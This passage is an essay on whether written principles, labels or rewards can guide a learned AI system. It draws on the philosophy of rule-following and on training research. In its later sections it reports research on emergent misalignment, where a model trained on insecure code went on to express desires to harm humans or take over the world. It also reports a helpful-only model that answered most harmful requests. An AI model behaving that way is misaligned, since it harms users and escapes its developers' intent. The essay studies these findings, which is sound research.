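# Whether written principles or reward labels can guide a learned AI system without prior practice in applying them

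## What counts as guidance and what counts as practice

Developers try to shape the behavior of artificial intelligence systems with written principles, labels such as "good" and "bad", and numerical scores called rewards. People guide one another by the same means, which work largely because the recipient already has some idea of what the words mean. But a learned AI system starts out as a large collection of random numbers. Researchers disagree about whether a principle, label or reward can guide such a system before it has practiced applying the concepts involved. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the words "guidance" and "practice" loosely.

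### From random numbers to an assistant

Most of the systems in question are large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training is any procedure that changes the weights.

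Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. A training program feeds the network books, articles, code and forum conversations, checks at each position how probable the network had made the token that really follows, and nudges the weights so as to make that token more probable next time. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the objective as maximising

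P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

which is the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The formula contains no term for truth or helpfulness. This stage yields a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role as anybody's assistant.

Continuing a document well can require some understanding of what it describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that nobody can reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of long multiplication. It also gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing a story like that requires some working model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. A base model has therefore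 processed many cases of people misleading one another before any developer writes a principle for it.

A developer can get a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant, without changing its weights, by formatting the input as a dialogue. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 prompt that contained fourteen sample conversations. Fine-tuning makes the change lasting by training the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often demonstrations of good answers, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that this objective does not specify where the demonstrations come from. People may write them, a stronger model may generate them, or the developer may keep the best of the model's own attempts. What fine-tuning can teach depends heavily on which source is used.

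In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it learns from. It produces an answer, and a scorer returns a number. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks the result, or a preference model, which is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The policy-gradient formula then converts the number into weight changes that make similar answers more or less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. In Srivastava and Aggarwal's account, the model's input at each step is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and its action is the next token, so the score is not part of either.

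### Four routes for a value

A value such as honesty can reach the network as text in its input at run time. Many products begin every conversation with a fixed set of instructions called a system prompt. *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution* (Frazier, 2026) gives an example from Claude, Anthropic's model, which is instructed to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting. Such instructions change the probabilities of the text that follows but not the network's weights, so their effect lasts only while they remain in the input. Teaching slides from UT Austin make the same distinction, listing pretraining and post-training as the only stages that change weights.

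Training on text changes the system's weights, and the text is no longer present afterwards. The text may state the principle, discuss it in an article, or demonstrate it without naming it.

A label tag is a short piece of text attached to a longer one. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a special marker for potentially unsafe content into training passages that a filter had scored as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. At run time, a search procedure steered the model away from continuations likely to contain the marker. It is unclear whether such a tag counts as a word. Unlike "good", which has a long history in human text, a newly invented marker reaches the network as a bare identifier, whatever English name the programmers gave it, and the network has to learn its meaning entirely from the passages around it.

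Prompts, training texts and tags all give the network text to process, whereas a reward score usually only scales a weight update. If an evasive answer scores 0.2, the network does not normally receive that number, or the reason for it, as input. A developer could include the score in a later prompt, but the network would then process it as text.

Real training mixes the routes. Anthropic has Claude use the company's constitution to produce material that explains the document, conversations where it might be relevant, fitting responses, and rankings of responses, all of which can go into the training of later models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added instructions to the system prompt while a model generated sample answers, then removed the instructions before training on those answers. The network was therefore trained on examples that the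 instructions had shaped, but never received the instructions themselves. Knowing that a developer trained a model "with a constitution" is thus not enough to tell what the model was given.

### What people mean by practice

In the widest sense, practice is exposure to human text that uses a concept. For deception, this includes novels with liars in them, records of fraud trials, and complaints about misleading adverts. In a narrower sense, practice requires worked cases, which pair a question with an answer that handles it properly. In the narrowest sense, the learner must make its own attempts and get feedback on them.

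Whether written principles can guide a system without prior practice depends on what counts as practice. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. None of these texts showed Pangolin responding in German, but the model did so when a prompt told it to respond as Pangolin. The statement therefore guided the model without practice, if practice means worked examples of this instruction or attempts at it with feedback. If practice also includes exposure to related text, the model did have practice, because it had learned German from human text and had presumably seen many sentences about which language somebody speaks.

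Feedback on attempts is the easiest kind of practice to do without. A base model with fourteen sample conversations in its prompt acts as an assistant although nobody has rewarded it for doing so, but the samples are themselves worked cases. Testing whether guidance can work without exposure requires a network that was not trained on human text.

### "Do not mislead the user", by every route

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The principle looks simple, but applying it requires distinguishing between cases. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the framework of tarot. It may write a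 persuasive essay on request. It may go by the name "Aria" in another company's product, but it should never directly deny that it is Claude. A harder case is a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Telling them that nothing could have been done would be kind but untrue. The constitution suggests pointing out that hindsight creates a clarity that was not available at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

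Suppose a developer prompts a randomly initialised network with the principle and the pet owner's question. The principle changes the output, as any change of input would, but the change is unrelated to what the principle means. The output is noise, and would still be noise if the principle were replaced with "Always mislead the user".

If this network is trained repeatedly on the sentence, it learns to complete "do not mislead the" with "user". If it is trained on a few hundred good answers to bereaved pet owners, it reproduces stretches of those answers but has learned nothing it could use to answer a question about a dead houseplant. It starts to generalise only when the training texts are vast and varied, and training on such texts is pretraining. Reward labels have the same limitation. The network can learn which strings are labelled "misleading", but it has no basis for applying that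 label to an answer unlike them.

Reward fares worst, because the network has to produce an answer before anyone can score it. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens. If each token is about equally likely, the chance of producing a given fifty-token answer is 1 in 50,000⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²³⁵. Many different answers would be acceptable, but far too few to make finding one likely. Every attempt is gibberish and earns the same score, so the scores can't show which attempts to reinforce. A scorer could give partial credit for real words, then for grammar, and so on, but it would then be teaching the language through rewards. Researchers who bring reward into pretraining have started with more capable networks. For example, the main experiments in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) began from a base model that could already write.

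*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running this comparison. The team tried the same methods on the model Olmo3-7B with random weights and after pretraining: examples in the prompt, training on task data, and adapters, which are small sets of added weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, the best score was 1.1% for the random network and 67.6% for the pretrained one. On instructions where a program can check compliance, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The 26.6% probably overstates the random network's ability, since nonsense can satisfy some of these instructions, such as to use no commas. Neither test concerns honesty and the team did not try rewards, so the results bear on misleading answers only by analogy.

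With a pretrained model, every route can draw on what the model has already learned. The principle in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that follows such words in human writing. Whether this helps the pet owner depends on whether the model links "mislead" with comforting falsehoods as well as with fraud. Statements about an assistant that never misleads can affect the model's behaviour, as the Pangolin statement did. The model can apply demonstrations about pets to houseplants because it already represents the two situations as alike. If pretraining has taught the model to tell candid text from evasive text, it can learn to associate a tag with that distinction.

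Reward now has attempts worth comparing. Li and Liu give the ideal result of training with a reward R and a drift penalty of strength β as

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and q is the probability after training. Say the starting model gives the comforting falsehood 60% of the time and the candid answer 2% of the time. The candid answer is thirty times rarer, and it overtakes once its lead in reward exceeds β · ln 30, or about 3.4β. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.34 is enough. Li and Liu add that this picture of reweighting breaks down as p₀ approaches zero, which is the random network's predicament.

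### Three positions

One position is that written principles or reward labels are enough to guide a system without prior practice. Hardly anyone would defend this for a randomly initialized network, but it is a serious view for a pretrained model. The Pangolin result is some evidence for it, though choosing the right language is much easier than knowing what to tell the pet owner.

The opposite position is that words and labels never suffice without practice. The philosophical argument for it is the regress of rules, which holds that a rule cannot apply itself. Frazier makes a similar argument from constitutional law, where abstract principles gain meaning through interpretation and application, and Claude presumably has to do the interpreting for its own constitution. This position is very hard to deny for language models if exposure to human text counts as practice, but Pangolin is already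 a counterexample if only worked cases count.

The remaining position is that guidance selects among abilities a model already has and adds little to them. In the version held by Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues set out to make precise, models similarly acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and later training only surfaces it. An experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this position well. It isolated 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the model solved all 29 even without reinforcement learning.

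Other results suggest the opposite, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. In *KARL* (2026), a model for search-based tasks was trained with reinforcement learning and then solved, in two attempts, problems that its base version had failed to solve in sixteen. But sixteen failures do not prove that the base version cannot solve a problem, because an answer that appears on average once in 64 attempts has a 78% chance of not appearing in sixteen. Li and Liu therefore define a model's reach as what it can practically produce within a stated budget, and under that definition the two findings need not conflict.

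*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) may offer the most relevant evidence on honesty. It tested how much of an aligned model's behaviour a base model could acquire through changes to its output layer alone. Those changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but the base model still fell short of the aligned one on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the choice of the output layer is arbitrary, since a base model can have an ability that changes to that layer don't bring out.

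## The philosophical argument that a rule cannot apply itself

The view that words and labels never suffice without practice draws on an argument much older than computers. A written principle covers many cases, so acting on it requires recognising that the case at hand is one of them. If this recognition always required a second principle about when to apply the first, then applying the second would require a third, and so on, and nobody could ever act. People do act on principles, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another. Few philosophers dispute this, but they disagree about what it shows.

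### Kant's physician and Carroll's tortoise

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A133/B172), Immanuel Kant distinguishes understanding, the ability to grasp rules, from judgment, the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argues that logic cannot give general directions for judgment, because any such direction would be another rule, and applying it would also require judgment. Kant concludes that judgment is a talent that people can exercise but cannot acquire by instruction. A physician, for example, may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still make mistakes with a patient, either from a lack of natural judgment or from too little practice on real cases.

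In a later essay on theory and practice, Kant repeats that rules for applying rules "would go on to infinity", and distinguishes this problem from having an incomplete theory. A physician, for example, may lack a rule that further experience can supply. The distinction matters when drafting principles for an AI system. If the system mishandles a case its principles don't cover, adding a sentence may fix the problem. But if the principles already cover the case, the system may misapply the new sentence too.

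Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found the same regress inside logic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles then needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook is nearly full, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, and he still has not accepted Z. He has all the information he needs but won't infer Z from A and B, and every sentence Achilles adds is another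 premise that requires the same kind of inference.

A language model with a principle in its prompt is in a similar position. The prompt is the notebook, and the network's weights have to draw the conclusion. Suppose the model does not get from "do not mislead the user" to a candid answer to the bereaved pet owner's question. The developer could add the definition of deception from Claude's constitution, which depends on whether the person would consent to the false belief. The model then has to work out what this pet owner would consent to. The definition may well help, because a model can be better at applying "consent" than "mislead", but it helps only if the model can already apply "consent".

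### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used the regress against those he calls intellectualists, who hold that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers the right propositions while or before performing it. But people can also consider propositions intelligently or stupidly. Considering them intelligently would then require another act of considering, which would require another in turn, so no intelligent act could begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

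Ryle's main example is a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent may be able to recite them all and still play stupidly. The right maxim may not come to mind when needed, and if it does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to use it. Ryle also describes lighting his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. A person can thus know a principle, and even agree that it applies, without acting on it. Similarly, a model that explains honesty well may not be honest, so testing what it can explain is a poor way to find out whether it is.

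Ryle thinks maxims can be useful. People who are already good at an activity extract them from what they do, and beginners then learn from them. As he puts it, "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He thinks maxims help only the half-trained, since complete novices cannot use them and experts no longer need them. If the same is true of networks, a written principle most helps a pretrained model that already applies it inconsistently.

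Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. You must also grasp this fact under what they call a practical mode of presentation, which someone who only watches a cyclist may lack. They argue partly from grammar, since "she knows how to ride" has the same structure as "she knows where to go" and "she knows whom to call", which plainly report knowledge of facts.

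Stanley and Williamson also attack the regress. They think it needs two premises: that every action draws on knowledge of how to do it, and that using knowledge always involves contemplating a proposition. The first premise holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. If contemplating is an intentional action, the second premise is false, because people often turn doorknobs using their knowledge that this opens doors, without stopping to contemplate it. If contemplating is not intentional, the first premise does not apply to it and the regress stops.

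Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* also questions whether Ryle had found two types of knowledge. Ryle's defenders answer that critics have misunderstood what he was denying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that intelligence requires special internal acts or a grasp of truths, and critics who appeal to mental states of grasping propositions assume what he disputes.

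Both sides of this dispute can accept that a learner may be able to recite a rule without having the skill to apply it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the stupid chess player does lack knowledge of some fact, but he lacks a practical grasp of it, which reciting sentences does not provide. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, draws a more modest conclusion from the regress, that at least some skills must work without instructions. Written instructions that involve a screwdriver, for example, are useful only to someone who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

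### The pupil who adds two

A stubborn critic could still hope that a sufficiently careful explanation would leave nothing to skill. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, tests this hope on about the simplest rule there is. A teacher trains a pupil to write number series on orders of the form "+n", with exercises and tests up to 1000. Then the teacher has the pupil continue the "+2" series past 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until 2000, then 6 until 3000, with the step growing in the same way after that. The two rules are

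teacher: f(n) = n + 2

pupil: g(n) = n + 2 if n < 1000; n + 4 if 1000 ≤ n < 2000; n + 6 if 2000 ≤ n < 3000; …

They agree on every exercise so far, so the exercises cannot show which of them the pupil has learned.

The teacher might explain, "Always add the same amount." The pupil says that he does, because to him adding 4 after 1000 is adding the same amount. Wittgenstein considers a better explanation, which is to write the next number but one every time. But the pupil may take the next number but one after 1000 to be 1004. The teacher can also write down that 1002 follows 1000, but that settles only one step, and however many steps the teacher writes down, infinitely many remain. Every explanation consists of words, and the pupil can reinterpret "same" or "next" at 1000 just as he reinterpreted "add". Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

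Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a shorter example, the series 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, and 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 by turns. They also give a cubic polynomial that fits the first three numbers and continues with 7004. It is easy to see how to construct such rules. The formula

n² − n + 2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

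yields 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3 whatever c is, because the last term vanishes at all three. At n = 4 it yields 14 + 6c. Setting c to 1165 gives their polynomial, and another choice of c will give any other fourth number.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned the puzzle into a sceptical argument about meaning. His example is a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now answers that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. None of the person's past answers rules this out. Kripke rejects the reply that the person was disposed all along to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition determines what someone will say and not what they ought to say. On Kripke's reading,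 Wittgenstein finds the standard for correct answers in the agreement of a community, which accepts some answers and corrects others.

Many readers think that Kripke made Wittgenstein too sceptical. Wittgenstein states the paradox in section 201, but then calls it a misunderstanding and concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in what they do, and when they run out of reasons, they go on as their training inclines them to. In section 189 he adds that a formula determines every step for people whose training brings them all to the same result. Other people might each respond to the formula differently, with complete certainty. If he is right, a rule is only as definite as people's established use of it.

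Any finite set of training examples likewise fits more than one rule. A thousand candid answers fit both "never mislead the user" and "never mislead the user except in situations unlike these". A network won't necessarily learn the second rule. Almost no human pupil taught to add 2 writes 1004 after 1000, although the exercises are consistent with it, because people find some continuations natural and others bizarre. Networks also tend to continue in some ways rather than others, and only experiments can show how closely their tendencies match ours.

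### Virtue and the limits of a code

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire virtues by exercising them, becoming just by doing just acts as they become builders by building. He considers the objection that only a just person could do just acts, and answers that a beginner can do them at someone else's direction, and only later does them knowingly, for their own sake and from a settled character. He compares people who discuss virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but ignore the prescription. He adds that the young can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, which concerns particular cases and takes years of experience.

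Practice in this sense is more than repetition. Ryle regrets that translators use "habituation" for what Aristotle describes, because the word suggests drill. A circus seal learns its tricks by drill, and a recruit learns to march the same way. But when the recruit learns to read maps, he also learns what a mistake is and how to correct it, and can then teach himself.

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell draws on Aristotle and Wittgenstein to argue that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. A kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires in each situation, which McDowell likens to perception. He denies that judgments need a formula behind them to be consistent or rational. Even when people continue the "+2" series, the formula alone does not make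 them continue it the same way. They do so because they share ways of responding. McDowell concludes that ethics should not have to meet a higher standard than arithmetic does.

McDowell's thesis goes beyond the regress, which would arise even with a perfect code because somebody would still have to apply it. McDowell denies that a perfect code is possible. In the pet owner's case, the regress implies that a model needs some ability to recognise misleading answers. McDowell would add that no expanded version of "do not mislead the user" could replace that ability.

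### What the regress requires of a trained network

A system that acts on words must have some disposition to apply them, and this disposition cannot consist entirely of further words. The regress argument does not establish where the disposition comes from. A computer's processor, for example, executes instructions because engineers built it to, without any practice and without reading other instructions about how to execute them.

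Wittgenstein describes people learning most of their concepts from a teacher who shows examples, has the pupil copy them, and responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. A learner who acquired the same disposition in another way would stop the regress of rules for applying rules just as well. A network therefore need not rehearse applying the word "mislead" before a principle that uses it can guide the network. It might get the disposition by training on text in which people accuse one another of misleading, make excuses and catch one another out.

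The regress is a strong reason to think a learned system needs practice, if practice includes exposure to human text. No designer can set billions of weights by hand, so only training can give a network a disposition to apply words. But the regress is no reason to think the system needs worked cases or its own attempts with feedback.

A defender of the narrower requirement could point out that predicting what honest people write is not the same as being honest. Ryle himself separates the ability to give good advice from the ability to behave well. This worry about language models is reasonable, but it concerns which dispositions a particular kind of training produces, and an argument about rules cannot settle that.

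### Whether a machine can follow a rule

Even if a network applies "mislead" reliably, some philosophers would deny that it follows the rule. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a machine can produce sums that match the rule of addition without following that rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge and correct you. A participant makes commitments and bears the consequences when others reject them. On this view, language models only produce outputs that people then judge. Fenoglio grants that models can report on some of their own internal states, and that groups of interacting models can settle on shared conventions, but denies that either ability makes them participants in such a practice. Greater capability would not help, because the criterion concerns a system's position in a practice and no behaviour could satisfy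 it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

The opposing view is that reliable application is enough. Lyre (2019) comes close to this view in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*. He discusses Wittgenstein's thought experiment in which a god creates a copy of part of England that exists for two minutes. A man in it does exactly what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to hold that the man is not calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. By that standard, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not play Go. Lyre finds the standard radical and assumes that, for all practical purposes, a machine can know rules.

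Lyre also thinks that systems trained on human text have an advantage over AlphaGo. Translation programs learn from sentences by members of a linguistic community, which gives the programs what he calls an indirect social grounding. He expected that a future system that could converse fluently and draw on knowledge from the internet could become a real member of that community. But a program could hold a conversation by looking up stored sentences, so he also wants some understanding of a system's internal structure before crediting it with intelligence.

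This dispute matters little to a developer trying to predict what a model will do. No behaviour could meet Fenoglio's criterion, so the developer cannot use it to tell which model will answer the pet owner candidly. The dispute does show that reliability has to be judged against a standard. A network might apply "mislead" with perfect consistency and still be wrong, like the pupil who writes 1004, because the standard is how people use the word.

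### Practical wisdom in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution applies many of these ideas. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads it as fundamentally Aristotelian. He counts only seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against one another without a fixed ranking. Anthropic favored cultivating judgment over imposing strict rules, and hoped that Claude would understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct any such rules itself. Rozenshtein identifies this ability with Aristotle's *phronesis*.

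Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, defended the choice in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking only for himself. His reasons resemble McDowell's. He argues that philosophers who try to turn moral common sense into rules usually lose some of its detail, and that someone who follows their rules may do worse than someone who relies on intuition. He also says that models already understand moral common sense and know what people's words mean, so the drafters do not need to define every term. They can include an important borderline case and its verdict as an example.

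Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways for a model to relate to such a document. It can treat the constitution as law and consult it about honesty in each case. Or it can absorb the constitution as character and simply value honesty, much as adults act on values their parents taught them without asking what their parents would want. Carlsmith says Anthropic's approach is much closer to the second. Such a model does not need to consult the text before acting, which is consistent with Ryle's view of skill. But when Anthropic grades training data against the constitution, the grader has to decide which answers fit it, so the need for judgment moves to an earlier stage of training.

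Rozenshtein objects that virtue ethics traditionally assumes a *polis*, a community with shared practices and a shared idea of the good life. Claude's users live all over the world and disagree about, for instance, how to weigh individual autonomy against family or collective harmony. He also notes that the constitution's drafters admit their framework is not fully neutral.

His objection is more serious for some principles than for others. Wittgenstein's teacher can correct the pupil because almost everyone continues "+2" in the same way. Nearly as many people agree that a shopkeeper who sells a painted brass ring as gold has misled the customer, and a model can learn this from the writings of almost any society. People disagree much more about whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the prognosis when the family asks the doctor not to. A model that has learned from people on all sides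 of that question has no single usage to continue, and an instruction to be wise does not specify whose idea of wisdom it should follow.

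## What pretraining on human text supplies

The regress argument implies that a network must learn to apply words through training, but it doesn't specify what kind. Large language models get much of this ability by predicting human text. Some earlier game-playing agents had to get it from rewards, which was very difficult.

### Learning to read from rewards

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game called Read to Fight Monsters. The agent receives a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document of rules that changes with every game. In one game, the document assigns goblins to the Order of the Forest and lists fanatical weapons as effective against fire monsters. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and a weapon that works only on the bat. To win, the agent must work out that the goblin is its target, pick up the sword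 and attack. It earns +1 for a win and −1 otherwise.

The agent had no pretrained language model. Trained directly on the full game, which people can win consistently, it won 23% of the time. It did better when it trained for 100 million time steps on the simplest version, then for 50 million more after each complication was added: moving monsters, larger teams and more natural English. It then won 65% of its training games and 55% of games with unfamiliar rules, whether on the same grid or a larger one. A version trained on the larger grid won only 43% of the unfamiliar games.

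This agent had the advantage that a goblin appeared on the grid as the word "goblin". *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removed that advantage in a game called Messenger. The agent fetches a message from one character and delivers it to another while avoiding enemies, and a manual describes who has which role. The characters appear as arbitrary symbols, so the agent can learn which symbol is the mage only from rewards. At the easiest stage, an adapted version of the agent from Read to Fight Monsters won 98% of its training games but 2.5% of new ones, where random play wins about 8%. It had memorised the characters' roles, and the new games assigned different ones.

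Hanjie and colleagues designed an agent, EMMA, that matches each symbol to sentences in the manual. EMMA won 85% of new games at the first two stages, although it could not learn the second without training on the first. At the hardest stage, two mages may differ in the manual only in whether they chase or flee. EMMA won 10% of new games at this stage, while expert humans won 84%. EMMA's average win rate on new second-stage games fell to 59% when some training manuals described what a character was not, with large differences between runs. A later agent, in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), outperformed EMMA and made some progress on the hardest stage.

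EMMA got some help from pretraining because it processed the manuals with BERT, an early language model whose weights stayed fixed. This probably explains why it still won 75% of games when the manual used synonyms that were not in its training data. EMMA had learned from rewards which symbol was the plane, and BERT could already relate "plane" to "airliner".

So a new manual helped these agents only after long practice with other manuals for the same game. A pretrained model, by contrast, has already processed words like "enemy" and "not" in millions of contexts. Messenger's main difficulty was learning which symbol each word referred to. A chatbot avoids this because it receives both the principle and the bereaved pet owner's case in words.

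### How prediction teaches the use of moral words

Suppose a forum post describes a landlord who tells a tenant that nobody has ever complained about damp, when in fact nobody has ever lived in the flat. The post continues, "That was technically true but misleading". A network that tracks only which words tend to occur together might give "misleading" a probability of 5% after "but". One that also represents what the landlord knew and what the tenant came to believe might give it 50%. The training penalty for a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave it, so the penalty falls from 3.0 to 0.7. Human writing contains a vast number of accusations, apologies, court judgments and advice columns, and representing the difference between what a speaker knows and what a listener comes to believe lowers the penalty in many of them, so training favours weights that encode this difference.

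Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay defending the view that pretraining produces much of a model's alignment, points out that a good predictor must learn the structure of such texts. A promise binds the speaker, and an accusation calls for a response. Someone making an excuse accepts that there is a standard and asks for an exception. Someone who writes "I didn't lie, I just didn't mention it" relies on readers to think that lying is worse. The essay calls what the model absorbs a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how concepts like help and harm relate.

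People often act in ways they don't approve of. Cosmos Institute cites a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with many rounds, where people return favours and retaliate, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The post-trained versions did better on one-round games, where people behave more as game theory recommends. If this is typical, a base model learns how people retaliate as well as the principles they approve of.

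### The persona selection account

A model can know how people use "misleading" and still mislead them, since it can continue the landlord's side of the conversation as well as the tenant's. In the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, later training determines which side the model takes by picking out one of the many characters a base model can simulate. On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, so training it to give answer y to prompt x makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

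The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. For each example, the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than honest change by a factor of

P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, honest).

Suppose a model initially treats an honest programmer as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an honest one to write a given piece of insecure code. After ten such pieces, the odds are about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After twenty, they favour a malicious programmer by about 1,000 to 1. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows why a small amount of unusual training data could have large effects.

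Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broadly bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, which have no obvious connection with programming. Training on narrow but harmless examples can also have broad effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

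The account also explains why the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Amplifying the pattern increases the bad behaviour, and suppressing it has the opposite effect. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction was already present in the base models, where it seems to represent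 helpful, professional people.

Training on insecure code could hardly teach a model that saboteurs tend to wish people harm. The model must already have associated sabotage with malice, most likely from pretraining. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies moral associations that later training can use. But these associations are between types of people, and a model that groups saboteurs with villains could still fail to give the pet owner a good answer.

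It is unclear how complete the account is. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides whether the assistant will be asked to solve an easy probability problem (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically treats the two as about equally likely in such tests. The user was reporting the flip, so the assistant's preferences had affected the user's text. The team suggests several explanations, including that the character's traits influence everything the model writes.

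### Narrow good examples

If narrow bad examples can make a model broadly bad, narrow good ones might make it broadly good. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026). They first fine-tuned it to follow instructions without any safety training. This "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from the HarmBench test, which cover hacking, chemical weapons, disinformation and similar harms.

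The team wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The Consequentialist one has the assistant judge actions by their outcomes, and the Deontological one sets duties that good outcomes cannot override. The Virtuous one has the assistant exercise excellent judgment. The Subordinate one, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, has it serve ends that humans choose.

For each constitution, the team made sets of 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to harmful requests. A small helpful-only model answered each harmful request, and the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 3 then criticised and rewrote the answer using the constitution. For example, asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the small model listed more than 35, beginning with gossip. Hermes replaced the list with a refusal under every constitution, but the reasons differed. Under the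 Consequentialist constitution, the reason was that the whole team would lose trust, and under the Deontological one, it was that a person should not be used merely as a means.

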